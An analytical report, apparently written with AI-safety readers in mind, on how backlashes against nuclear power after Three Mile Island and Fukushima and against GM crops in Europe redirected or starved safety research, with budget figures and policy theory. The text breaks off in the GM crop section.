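# How technology backlashes have shaped the safety research that followed them

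## Backlashes, safety research and how one affects the other

A backlash against a technology is a broad and lasting turn of public or political opinion against it, whether or not an accident prompted it. Safety research is work meant to find, measure or reduce the harm a technology can do. Nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops, social media and autonomous vehicles have all gone through a backlash, and each one affected safety researchers as well as the industry. Some researchers gained funding, while others lost the data or experiments their work depended on. This history now interests people who argue for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, because a backlash against AI could help or damage that research.

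Opposition has to be both broad and lasting to count as a backlash. There is no agreed threshold, but a week of bad headlines is clearly not enough. Activist groups in Europe questioned the safety of GM crops from the 1980s, but most people hardly knew what the technology was, so this was not yet a backlash. The backlash came later, as the share of people opposed rose between 1996 and 1999 from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain, according to *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI*, a history of the European protests that looks for lessons for AI campaigners.

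Safety research is harder to define. An engineer who teaches a driverless car to recognise a cyclist at night removes a hazard, but also adds an ability without which nobody would buy the car. A seed company that runs a feeding trial on rats may want to know whether the crop is harmful, but it also needs the result for its application to the regulator. Outsiders rarely know enough about motives to sort such work by them. Sorting it by who pays is easier, but would exclude nearly everything that car companies do about crashes. Perhaps the most useful test is whether an unfavourable result can delay the product or reach people outside the company, which does not happen in ordinary product development. Even this test leaves a large grey area, which matters most after a backlash, when a company under attack has good reason to relabel its ordinary engineering as safety work. Some of the growth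 in reported safety spending after a scandal may therefore come from relabelling.

### What an observer can measure afterwards

The effect of a backlash on safety research can be traced through four things that leave a record. The first is money, which includes budgets, grants and the salaries they pay for, corrected for inflation. The second is the set of questions that researchers ask, which shows up in calls for proposals and the subjects of published papers. The third is access to data or test objects, which can often be counted, for example as the number of field trials a government permits or the number of test cars on public roads. The fourth is the rules in force, including legal definitions, which sometimes stay fixed long after the knowledge behind them has changed.

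Safety research depends on money, people, data and test objects. A backlash can increase some of these while reducing others, so a single figure for "support for safety research" is likely to mislead. In this report, safety research is *redirected* when it continues at similar or greater strength but on different questions, and *starved* when it loses resources it needs.

An invented example shows why both terms are necessary. Suppose a country spends 10 million a year on the safety of some technology and has 20 outdoor test sites. Each site costs 300,000 a year to run, so 6 million goes to the sites and 4 million to laboratory work. After a backlash, the government doubles the budget to 20 million, but local opposition closes half of the sites. The remaining ten cost 3 million, and the other 17 million goes to laboratories, computer models and surveys of public attitudes.

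Measured by money alone, this is a success. But suppose researchers also want to know whether the technology causes a rare kind of damage that has a 2 percent chance of appearing at any given site in any given year. With 20 sites, they collect 100 site-years in five years, and their chance of seeing the damage at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. With ten sites, they collect 50 site-years in the same period, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. They would need ten years to get back to 87 percent. The extra 10 million does not shorten that time, because the researchers are short of sites to observe.

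So the country has redirected its research programme as a whole and starved its field research. Both can be true because the terms apply to lines of research, and a technology usually has several. The word "needs" in the definition of starved also matters, because closing the sites would have hindered the researchers very little if a laboratory test could have detected the same damage.

### The four cases

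| Technology | Trigger | Year | Main targets of blame | Who paid for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (United States) | Partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania | 1979 | The plant's owner and operators, the reactor's manufacturer, the federal regulator | The federal government and the electricity companies |
| GM crops (Europe) | No disaster; a food scare over beef, the first GM imports, a cloned sheep | 1996–97 | Seed companies, above all Monsanto, and the authorities that approved the crops | The European Union and national governments; companies, for studies in their own applications |
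| Social media | News that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users | 2018 | Facebook, the consultancy, and the academic who had collected the data | Universities, public funders and foundations, often with data from the platforms |
| Autonomous vehicles (United States) | An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona; a Cruise robotaxi dragged one in San Francisco | 2018 and 2023 | Uber and the safety driver in its car; Cruise | Mostly the companies that built the cars |

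GM crops stand out in the table because nobody could point to harm they had caused. European opinion was moved by mad cow disease and the arrival of the crops in 1996, then by the cloning of Dolly the sheep in February 1997. *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI* describes these events as not logically connected to GM food. It contrasts the crops with nuclear power and ozone-depleting chemicals, both of which had well-known events that demonstrated a potential for large-scale harm. It puts only 50 to 60 percent confidence in the claim that GM crops had no such event, which seems low given how little evidence there is against it.

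### Focusing events

Political scientists use the term *focusing event* for a sudden, widely noticed event that draws political attention to a problem. John Kingdon applied it loosely in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, where it covered crises, disasters, powerful symbols that caught on, and policymakers' personal experiences.

*After Disaster*, Birkland's study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, uses a tighter definition. The event must be sudden and relatively rare. It must do harm, or reveal that greater harm is possible, and the harm must fall mainly on a particular place or group of people. Officials and the public must also learn of it at about the same time. This last condition matters politically because an agency that knows about a fault months ahead can prepare its own account of what went wrong, while one that finds out with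 everyone else has to compete with its critics over the explanation.

In a later paper, Birkland argued that Kingdon's original notion was too broad. He was also somewhat cautious about the idea that events make matters clearer and so speed up policies aimed at the "real" problem. On this account, an event reliably gives advocates better rhetorical material, but the policy they favour may not fit the cause of the accident.

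How to classify GM crops depends on how broadly "focusing event" is defined. Kingdon's definition includes Dolly the sheep as a symbol that caught on, while Birkland's stricter one excludes her because she harmed nobody. Mad cow disease meets Birkland's definition, but as an event about beef and animal feed. An accident in one industry can therefore contribute to a backlash against another, and researchers in the second industry may then face demands for safety work that have little to do with the effects of their own technology.

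### Streams and windows

Attention alone does not produce a policy or a research programme. In his larger theory, the multiple streams framework, Kingdon tried to identify what else is needed. He built on the 1972 "garbage can" model of organisations, in which, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon sorted this disorder into three streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a matter for government, whether through a major event or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years and without a crisis in mind. The politics stream consists of the public mood, elections and pressure from organised interests. A *policy window* is the short period in which the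 three streams come together and somebody can get a proposal adopted. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis stress that the framework is meant for conditions of ambiguity, in which there is more than one way to think about the same problem. An accident involving a new technology can usually be interpreted in more than one way.

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) conclude that solutions may have to exist before policymakers take an interest in a problem, because attention often moves on before anyone can work out options from scratch. They add that many windows for major change open, but most close before anyone can use them. For safety research, this would mean that a backlash tends to fund studies that somebody had already designed. A group with a costed proposal ready has an advantage over a group with a better idea but no proposal, so the questions that get money after an accident may reflect the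 concerns of the years before it.

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, divided the life of a public issue into five stages. At first, only experts and interest groups worry about the problem. The public then discovers it with alarm and expects a quick solution. In the third stage, more people realize what a solution would cost, and in the fourth, they gradually lose interest. The last stage is a long period in which attention returns only occasionally. Downs added that institutions founded during the alarm almost always survive into this last stage, so an issue that has been through the cycle receives more effort on average than one the public has yet to discover.

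Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested whether a burst of public concern can leave government permanently more active in a field. They recorded 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 on which the United States government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and grouped them by policy area and decade. In defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the busiest decade than before it. Activity in housing, which also peaked in the 1940s, did not rise in the same way: there were 16 events in the 1930s, then 13, 20 and 16 in the three decades after the peak. The study gives the claim some support, although it counted changes to government organisations rather than funding for research.

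### Collingridge's dilemma

These theories explain when governments act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge asked whether they can know enough to act well. According to the account of his argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996), people can prevent a technology's unwanted effects only under two conditions. Somebody has to know about the harm or foresee it, and the technology still has to be open to change. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, change is easy but the harms are unknown. By the time the harms are apparent, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow".

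Collingridge's example was the car. Its design and use would have been easy to change in 1908, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the consequences of lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the effects, but other technologies had come to depend on the car, so changing it meant changing them too. There is also a political obstacle. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma in practice, points to the constituencies that form around a technology and gain an interest in keeping it.

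Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake comes to light quickly and costs little to undo, rather than to rely on better forecasting. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but overlook the remedies, including keeping several technical options open and making experts less dogmatic.

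Croy raises a good objection to this advice. Ease of correction, which Collingridge called corrigibility, costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires knowing how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. Collingridge says nobody can know that early on. If nobody in 1908 could have foreseen smog, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring it either. Croy concludes that prediction must be a matter of degree. The consequences of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908, and with most technologies people are somewhere between knowing nothing about the consequences and learning about them too late.

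If Croy is right, the role of safety research in the dilemma is to move a technology from ignorance towards usable forecasts while it is still practical to change. A backlash affects how much control is possible. It can weaken the groups that protect a mature technology, allowing late changes that were politically impossible a year earlier. But an early backlash may bring strict control when little is known, and if that control also stops the experiments, the ignorance that justified it will persist.

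### The difficulty of proof

Showing that something changed after a backlash is much easier than showing that the backlash caused the change. For example, a research budget might be 40, 50 and 60 million in the three years before an accident and 70, 80 and 90 million in the three years after. The budget grew by 10 million a year throughout, so the accident may have added nothing, even though a report on its legacy could truthfully say that average funding rose by 60 percent, from 50 to 80 million.

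The error can also be in the opposite direction. Suppose the budget fell from 60 to 50 to 40 million in the three years before the accident, then stayed at 40 million for the three years after it. The average dropped, so the accident appears to have hurt the research. But if the earlier decline would otherwise have continued, the next three budgets would have been 30, 20 and 10 million, and the accident added 60 million in total.

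Governments usually settle budgets well ahead, so the money spent in the year of an accident reflects earlier decisions. Peters and Hogwood distrusted budget changes on their own as a sign of political attention, because budgets also change through inertia, such as when more people become entitled to a benefit. Of the 74 organisational changes they found in energy policy, 40 fell between 1970 and mid-1982, a period that includes Three Mile Island, but they trace the surge to the environmental movement and the energy crisis of that decade. Anyone who credits the reactor accident with a change in American energy research has to separate its effect from that of the oil price. There is a similar doubt about GM crops, since opposition in many European countries was already high before the events of 1996 and 1997.

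The choice of cases is also biased. Nuclear power, GM crops, social media and autonomous vehicles are well known because their backlashes had large effects. If Cairney and Zahariadis are right that most policy windows close unused, research must have continued unchanged after many other scandals and near misses, and few people have written the history of those.

There is sometimes stronger evidence, such as a budget request or call for proposals that cites the accident as its reason. A sharp break in a trend that had been steady for years is also more persuasive than a difference between two averages, especially if research on a comparable technology, or in a country without the backlash, shows no break at the same date.

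## Nuclear power: research money and research questions after Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the secondary cooling loop of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island stopped. The backup pumps delivered no water either, because of a botched maintenance procedure. Pressure rose inside the reactor until a relief valve opened as designed, but the valve then stuck open. An indicator in the control room wrongly showed it as closed. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004) describes operators who worried more about overfilling the system than about losing coolant from the core. They shut down pumps that the core needed, and much of the fuel melted. The containment building kept in most of the radioactivity, and a presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny expected the release to have a negligible effect on physical health.

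Engineers class Three Mile Island as a small loss-of-coolant accident. In a large one, such as a main pipe break, the pressure collapses and automatic systems flood the core with low-pressure pumps. In a small one, the pressure stays high, so those pumps are of little use and much more depends on the operators. Safety work had long concentrated on large breaks.

The American backlash against nuclear power began before the accident at Three Mile Island. Local opposition to new plants was growing by the late 1960s, and the national dispute became more bitter through the 1970s. Some of the changes in safety research that people associate with the accident therefore also began before it.

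### The Reactor Safety Study

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates accident risk by adding up the probabilities of chains of failures. Early reactor designers instead listed "credible" mishaps, such as a loss of outside power, and engineered the plant to survive each of them. This approach relied on engineers' judgment of what was credible and gave no overall probability of a disaster (Bartel, *WASH-1400*, 2016).

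Engineers calculate such a number with a fault tree, which starts from the disaster and works backwards. Suppose they want to know how often a reactor will lose coolant through a stuck relief valve without anybody stopping it. In this invented example, the valve opens once every two years and sticks once in 100 openings, so it sticks open 0.005 times a year. The operators miss the fault if the indicator is wrong or if they misread a correct indicator. Each has a probability of 5 percent, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75 percent. Multiplying 0.005 by 0.0975 gives about 0.00049 accidents a year, or one in roughly 2,050 years of operation. A country with 70 such reactors should expect one about every 29 years.

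The answer depends heavily on the figure for human error, which is the hardest to measure. The interval for one reactor grows to about 3,400 years if operators misread the indicator 1 percent of the time, and shrinks to about 380 years if they misread it half the time.

Multiplying failure probabilities also assumes that the failures are independent. If two backup pumps each fail once in 100 starts, they should both fail once in 10,000. But if one pump failure in ten comes from a maintenance mistake that disables both pumps, they will fail together about once in 925 starts. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, ran into this problem in 1965, when a contractor put the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. AEC officials found this impossibly optimistic and attributed the error to failures with a common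 cause.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) updated a 1957 study of what a large reactor accident could do, hoping that low probabilities would soften the findings. The consequences looked even worse than in the 1957 study because reactors had grown, so the AEC left the update unpublished. In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see it. The AEC refused, but promised a new study that would cover probabilities as well as consequences. Political opposition therefore prompted the most influential reactor safety study of the decade, years before Three Mile Island.

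Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work with Saul Levine of the AEC. It cost $3 million and took more than 50 people about three years. The team concluded that serious accidents were more likely than experts had assumed but that most would do less harm. They also found that small leaks mattered much more than people had thought and that large pipe breaks mattered less. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory duties, published the final Reactor Safety Study in October 1975.

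AEC officials had wanted reassurance from the study, and its executive summary was more reassuring than the calculations justified. Before the study was published, the AEC's chairman had told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. In 1977, after complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven experts led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The Lewis group praised the method but judged that Rasmussen's team had badly underestimated the uncertainties and had dealt inadequately with earthquakes, fires and human error. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and warned its staff to be careful with the technique.

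NRC historian Thomas Wellock writes in *The Reactor Safety Study* that risk assessment was dead at this point and that the accident brought it back two months later. The accident did bear out the warning about small leaks, though a single accident cannot confirm an estimated probability. The match was also looser than this account suggests, because Rasmussen's team had analysed a different manufacturer's reactor, and their fault trees contained no sequence in which operators misread a meter and turned off pumps they needed.

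Not everyone had abandoned the method. According to Bartel, Levine, who had become the NRC's director of research, had been trying since 1976 to fill the study's gaps, and the January criticism led his office to plan more work. Most of the new studies began in the aftermath of the accident. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studied earthquakes, and Sandia National Laboratories studied fires and human error, all of which the Lewis group had listed as omissions in 1978. The accident probably determined when the work started and how warmly the agency received it, but reviewers had already set much of its agenda. This is the order Cairney and Zahariadis would expect, with proposals existing before an issue gets attention.

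After the method's revival, the NRC was slow to expand its use. In 1982 the agency's chairman called it important for licensing reviews and for choosing research priorities, but the NRC did not adopt a general policy of using it more widely until 1995. The backlash had helped to create the method, but reactor owners took it up sooner than the NRC, for their own purposes. In 1981 the industry began a large study of severe accidents, and by 1984 it was using the results to argue that the NRC did not need new rules for such accidents.

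### New questions, mostly with old money

The accident redirected the NRC's reactor safety research within months. In September 1979 the NRC (1979) told the White House budget office that it had moved $12 million of that year's research money to questions arising from the accident. For 1980 it planned to spend $58.7 million on them, of which $24.2 million would be new money, if Congress agreed, and $34.5 million, or nearly 60 percent, would come from existing research. The agency expected that in the longer run most of the redirected money would come from research on large pipe breaks.

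The new programme included computer models of small leaks, better training simulators for operators, and studies of the instruments and displays that operators need in an emergency. The NRC also wanted to know how hydrogen behaves in a damaged reactor and to examine the melted fuel. Its request included $3.0 million for research on nuclear waste, which had little to do with the accident. Another item, in the budget for 1981, was a programme of safety improvements that the agency had already proposed before the accident. It had wanted $4.4 million for this programme in 1980 but received $1.0 million, and it asked again after the accident.

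*Nuclear reactor safety research since Three Mile Island* (Mynatt, 1982), published in *Science*, described how research priorities had changed. The plant had released between 2.4 and 13 million curies of radioactivity, but only 13 to 17 curies were radioactive iodine, one of the more dangerous products of a reactor accident. Researchers therefore began to pay much more attention to the chemistry of fission products, the radioactive materials that form when uranium splits. The core had been severely damaged without melting through the reactor vessel, which led to the study of "degraded" cores, a condition between normal operation and complete meltdown. Because the operators had made the accident worse, the emphasis also moved from equipment reliability to human reliability.

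These were sensible questions, and the accident supplied evidence that no experiment had produced, but some of the questions could have been asked earlier. In 1977 an operator at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio had stopped a similar loss of coolant by closing a second valve. That same year Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, drafted an analysis of how the water level in one part of the system could mislead operators about the amount of coolant in the core. Walker recounts that the reactor's manufacturer and the NRC both received drafts, but neither found them urgent or convincing enough to pursue. In this case safety research had produced a useful answer in time, but it did not reach the people running the plants.

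### How much of the growth came from the accident

*NRC Safety Research Program Budget* (1990) contains the best long series of figures on research money. It is a letter to the NRC's chairman from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent technical experts who advise the agency. Michelson, by then the committee's chairman, signed it. The amounts below are in millions of constant 1975 dollars. "Research support" is money for research projects and excludes the salaries of the NRC's own staff.

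| Fiscal year | Whole agency | Research support | Research as share of agency | Research staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 148.1 | 61.2 | 41.3% | 94 |
| 1981 | 294.6 | 129.5 | 44.0% | 155 |
| 1983 | 277.4 | 110.0 | 39.7% | 140 |
| 1991 (proposed) | 218.0 | 36.1 | 16.6% | 120 |

Research support more than doubled between 1975 and 1981, but the table skips the four years before the accident, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came before it. The NRC's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 1981* (1980) puts the research office's total obligations at $157.4 million in 1979, with estimates of $204.1 million for 1980 and $228.2 million for 1981. Fiscal 1979 began in October 1978, so the agency had fixed most of that year's research budget before the accident.

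The office's totals cover more than research support and are not adjusted for inflation, but they allow a rough estimate of research support in 1979. Total spending that year was 69 percent of the estimate for 1981. Applying that ratio to the advisory committee's figure for research support in 1981, $197 million in that year's dollars, gives about $136 million for 1979. The committee's figures also imply that prices rose by 52 percent between 1975 and 1981. If they rose at a steady rate, they were up about 32 percent by 1979, which makes $136 million worth about $103 million in 1975 dollars.

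On this estimate, research support rose from 61 to 103 million before the accident could have had much effect, and by only another 27 million afterwards. About 60 percent of the increase therefore came too early for Three Mile Island to have caused it. That share could easily be wrong by ten points, because the conversion assumes that research support was a constant fraction of the office's spending. But only a very large error would make the accident responsible for most of the growth.

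The NRC's total budget shows a similar pattern. By December 1978, its commissioners had approved a 1980 budget of $389.1 million, and the White House had offered $363.6 million. Even the lower figure was 11 percent above the agency's 1979 budget. After the accident, the NRC asked for a supplement of about $50 million. But about ten weeks after the accident, a House subcommittee cut the original 1980 request by some $20 million, and the NRC had to ask the Senate to restore the money.

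Public opposition may still have contributed to the earlier growth in research money. Critics had been asking since before 1972 whether emergency cooling systems would work, and the AEC held a contentious hearing on the subject that year. If this pressure did contribute, the backlash as a whole increased research budgets more than Three Mile Island alone did.

### The long decline

Research support fell by 72 percent between 1981 and the proposed budget for 1991, which at a steady rate would mean halving about every five and a half years. The budget of the whole agency fell by 26 percent over the same period. Research lost $93.4 million while the agency as a whole lost only $76.6 million, so the money for everything else rose by about 10 percent.

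As Downs would have predicted, the NRC kept much of its growth. After inflation, its 1991 budget was still 47 percent above the 1975 level, but its research support was 41 percent below it. Measuring the legacy of the nuclear controversy by counting agencies or staff would miss this fall in research support.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards considered several reasons for the decline. The NRC's commissioners might have decided that nuclear power was mature and most technical questions answered, or the administration or Congress might have ordered the cuts. But the committee gave most weight to an administrative reason, which was that most research money went to laboratories and universities, and an agency can cut outside contracts more easily than it can dismiss its own employees. Asked about the budget, NRC staff described the largest part, which covered salaries, rent and travel,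 as "nondiscretionary". Under questioning, they conceded that the commissioners had given them no explicit guidance to treat it that way.

The staffing figures support the committee. The number of people managing research fell by only 23 percent between 1981 and 1991, while the project money per person fell from about $835,000 to $301,000 in 1975 dollars. If the NRC had simply lost interest in research, its research staff would probably have shrunk more in line with project funding.

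The accident may have made this problem worse. Kemeny's commission and the NRC's own investigators had criticised the agency's oversight of working plants, and one response was to station more inspectors at them. Congress provided 146 positions and $14.6 million for this in 1980 alone. Inspectors are employees whose work is more visible to Congress than a study of fission-product chemistry. When the total budget later shrank, they competed with researchers for it. No document proves that the inspectors displaced the research, but the committee listed a belief that plants needed more inspection among the reasons research might have become a lower priority.

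By 1990 the budget cuts had left safety research short of people and test facilities, and more money could not quickly repair the damage. The committee reported that university programmes had essentially ceased in most areas and that national laboratories were moving their better people to more attractive work. The NRC had stopped using large-scale test facilities, and the results of several expensive experiments had been lost. The committee was asking for a larger research budget, so it had reason to emphasise the losses. But it had also criticised parts of the programme for years, and its budget figures came from the NRC.

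### What happened to human error

Almost everyone who investigated Three Mile Island agreed that the industry and its regulator had neglected human error. An NRC task force called this neglect the primary deficiency in reactor safety technology revealed by the accident. Research on human error should therefore have been less likely than any other line of research to lose its funding.

In the mid-1980s, however, a committee of the National Research Council found virtually no human-factors research in the annual budget of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The National Academies' *Eliminating Barriers to an Effective Program of Nuclear Safety Research* treats this as a sign of serious problems in how the agency set priorities. The committee blamed management more than money and doubted that stable funding alone would help. It found no research philosophy behind the programme, and long-range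 plans that merely described current projects. The NRC had also merged its research office with the office that wrote standards, and people from the standards side had gradually taken over managing the research.

It also found that weak public support for nuclear power made careers in the field uncertain, which reduced the supply of researchers and research managers. A backlash can therefore leave research short of people even while governments are still funding it.

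Research on human error was neglected for a long time. *Nuclear Safety Research* (1998), a report to Congress by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, described research on dangerous human errors as still in the planning stages, although evidence from plants continued to show that it was needed. Three years later, at the NRC's *Briefing on Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research (RES) Programs and Performance* (2001), a member of the committee told the commissioners that they still needed to define what they wanted to achieve in the field.

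This may be partly because the work had moved elsewhere. In December 1979 the electricity companies that owned nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Its teams visit each plant, compare its operation with the best practice elsewhere and give management a rating. INPO also circulates lessons from mishaps, which might have helped with Davis-Besse, and runs the system that accredits operator training. The companies had a strong common interest in this because another accident at the worst-run plant would have hurt all of them.

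INPO still exists, so it has outlasted the rise in research money that followed the accident. It is less clear how much of its work counts as safety research. INPO aims to spread good practice rather than to discover how people fail, and it keeps its plant ratings confidential. An independent researcher who wanted to know how often operators misread an instrument could not have relied on it for data. The NRC also created an office of about 20 people to collect and analyse reports from working plants. That office remained separate for much of the next two decades before becoming part of the research office. In both cases, learning from accidents became routine work with a permanent staff, which seems to have protected it better than research contracts would have.

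### Cuts in the 1990s and the rival explanations

Research resources kept falling after the committee's warning, by 23 percent in 1996, 19 percent in 1997 and 16 percent in 1998, a total loss of 48 percent in three years. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told Congress that, with less money overall, the NRC had to give priority to inspecting plants and handling licences. Recent, well-publicised events at particular plants had strengthened the case for inspection. Public attention to reactor safety had helped to fund research after 1979, but by the 1990s it was a reason to spend the money on inspection instead. The agency deferred research on fires and had not developed methods for assessing risk while a reactor is shut down, although the Lewis group had raised both subjects 20 years earlier.

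By 2001 the NRC's chairman was worried enough to ask a panel of outside experts whether the agency was spending too little on research. The panel looked at the projects that the research office considered worthwhile but could not fund, rather than at the size of past cuts, and concluded that the office was short by $4 million to $12 million a year. This is a better test than comparing budgets with their historical peak, because some of the work funded at the peak had been finished. It also points to a smaller shortfall than the large percentage cuts suggest.

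General budget cuts, rather than the accident or the backlash, can account for part of the decline in research support in the 1980s. If research support had kept its 44 percent share of the agency's budget, it would have fallen by $34 million between 1981 and 1991, to about $96 million (in 1975 dollars). It actually fell by $93 million. The agency's shrinking budget therefore explains a little over a third of the fall, and the rest came from choices within the budget.

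The effect of the halt in reactor orders is harder to judge, but it probably reduced political support for safety research more than it reduced the need for it. Orders had begun to collapse several years before the accident, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected, and American companies ordered no new reactors for decades after 1978. With no new designs coming, the NRC had fewer future licences to prepare for, and the research had less support in industry. But safety researchers still had questions to study, because plants ordered earlier continued to open during the 1980s and existing ones aged.

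Another explanation for the decline is that some of the research had succeeded. Extensive experiments had confirmed that emergency cooling systems would cope with the worst credible loss-of-coolant accident, which the advisory committee cited as a triumph that might save the industry about $8 billion in capital costs. Research on a settled question should shrink. The NRC had also told the White House in 1979 that work related to the accident would need no special effort after 1981, so it never planned for all the extra money to last. Neither point explains why human-factors research disappeared, since nobody thought that question was settled.

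The accident's effect on research questions is much easier to establish than its effect on research funding. The NRC cited Three Mile Island as its reason for moving funds in 1979, and the research subjects changed at once. The research budget was already growing before the accident, peaked about two years after it, and then fell for reasons that had more to do with how a government agency protects its staff than with the accident.

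### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The cores of three reactors overheated and melted to some degree. Hydrogen explosions damaged the buildings, and tens of thousands of people had to leave their homes. The accident was far worse than Three Mile Island, but for American researchers it happened abroad, under another country's regulator.

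Congress still responded by providing $59 million to the Department of Energy's nuclear office for 2012 and ordering the office to give priority to "meltdown-resistant, accident-tolerant nuclear fuels", according to the NRC's *Origins of Accident Tolerant Fuel*. Yet the NRC's own review of the lessons of Fukushima had documented no shortcomings in the fuel's design. The plant had lost its power supply because a tsunami flooded its generators. This is the kind of mismatch between policy and cause that Birkland warned about.

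Congress chose a product for engineers to develop, fuel that could tolerate heat for longer, and had not asked researchers which gaps in knowledge mattered most. The choice was still defensible. The metal tubes that hold ordinary reactor fuel react with very hot steam and give off hydrogen, the gas that exploded in Japan. More tolerant fuel would give operators more time, whatever had caused the loss of cooling.

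A 2019 law moved the programme further towards ordinary product development. It defines accident-tolerant fuel as technology that both makes an existing reactor more resistant to accidents and lowers the cost of its electricity. Under a literal reading, a fuel that made reactors much safer but slightly more expensive would not qualify.

Other countries moved more slowly and left researchers more room to choose the questions. In June 2013 the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body based in Paris, set up the Senior Expert Group on Safety Research Opportunities Post-Fukushima (SAREF). The group, which had experts from twelve countries and was chaired by Japan's regulator, had to identify gaps in knowledge that information from the damaged plant could help fill. Its 2016 report recommended starting with small projects, with a second phase three to five years later as more evidence came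 out of the reactors. This kind of research takes time because nobody can sample melted fuel until robots or workers can reach it, and public attention has usually moved on by then.

The NRC joined such projects, but its own programme left limited room for them. In 2014 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Review and Evaluation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Safety Research Program* found that more than 75 percent of the agency's research served specific needs of its other offices. Only a small part of the budget went to subjects that might become critical in five to ten years. This arrangement had an advantage after the cuts of the 1990s because offices defend studies they have requested, but they are unlikely to request research on dangers they have not thought of. The committee also warned that international collaborations were often the first to suffer when resources declined.

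Several of the international projects were close to completion in 2025. Farmer, Fuketa and colleagues (2025), in *Summary Report of the Workshop on Future Research for Accident Management Enhancement*, credit them with a better understanding of how such accidents progress and where the melted fuel ends up. The Nuclear Energy Agency plans new projects for 2025 to 2030, including upgrades to test facilities. Researchers still lack good answers on how a reactor vessel fails, how containment gives way, and how fission products behave over long periods. In 1982, Mynatt had already reported a new emphasis on fission-product chemistry. In the debate over the 2012 budget, senators had urged "near-term qualification" of accident-tolerant fuels, which Farmer and colleagues still list among the fuels that need experiments with irradiated material.

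## Genetically modified crops: more safety studies, fewer field trials

American nuclear researchers lost funding while many of their questions were still open. European researchers who studied the safety of GM crops received more public funding, but the outdoor experiments they relied on became rare. A GM crop carries a gene inserted in a laboratory, most often so that it survives a weedkiller or resists insects.

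### From the first imports to the moratorium

EU law treated field trials and sales of GM crops separately. To run a field trial, a company or university notified the authority of the country where it meant to plant. Selling a GM crop required a decision involving all the member states. The backlash stopped approvals for sale but left field trials legal.

The EU kept approving genetically modified crops until October 1998, about two years after European opinion began to turn against them. Some governments soon began banning approved crops under a safeguard clause in the law. Austria, Luxembourg, France, Italy, Greece and Germany eventually did so, and the USTR, the American trade office, argued that they had no scientific evidence for the bans.

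Lheureux and Menrad (2004), in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*, date the moratorium to a meeting of environment ministers in June 1999. Denmark, Italy, Luxembourg, France and Greece agreed to suspend all applications until the EU had stricter rules on safety, labelling and traceability. Germany and Belgium joined them in October 2001. The EU passed no law announcing the moratorium and denied that there was one. After complaints from the United States, Canada and Argentina, the WTO (2006), which settles international trade disputes, found that a general de facto moratorium had applied from June 1999 to August 2003.

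### The money and the trials

The European Commission has twice added up its spending on the safety of genetically modified organisms (GMOs), which include microbes and animals as well as crops. *EC-sponsored research on safety of genetically modified organisms* covers 81 projects from 1985 to 2000, which received about €70 million. Its sequel, *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* (2010), covers 50 projects from 2001 to 2010, which received about €200 million.

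Over the same years, the number of field trials fell sharply. Lheureux and Menrad found that notifications of trials with GM plants fell by 76 percent between 1998 and 2001. A *Nature Biotechnology* news report, reproduced in GMWatch's *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (2003), gives the numbers as 254 and 61. A later count, in the European Commission's *GMO field trials in Europe and worldwide* (2008), shows a peak of 264 in 1997, a low of 56 in 2002 and a partial recovery to 111 by 2007. This count can also be used to compare yearly averages before and after a new directive on GMO releases took effect in October 2002.

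| | Earlier period | Later period | Later divided by earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU money for GMO safety research, per year | €4.7 million (1985–2000) | €20 million (2001–2010) | 4.3 |
| EU money per project | €0.9 million | €4 million | 4.6 |
| Field-trial notifications per year | 165 (October 1991 to October 2002) | 83 (October 2002 to December 2007) | 0.5 |

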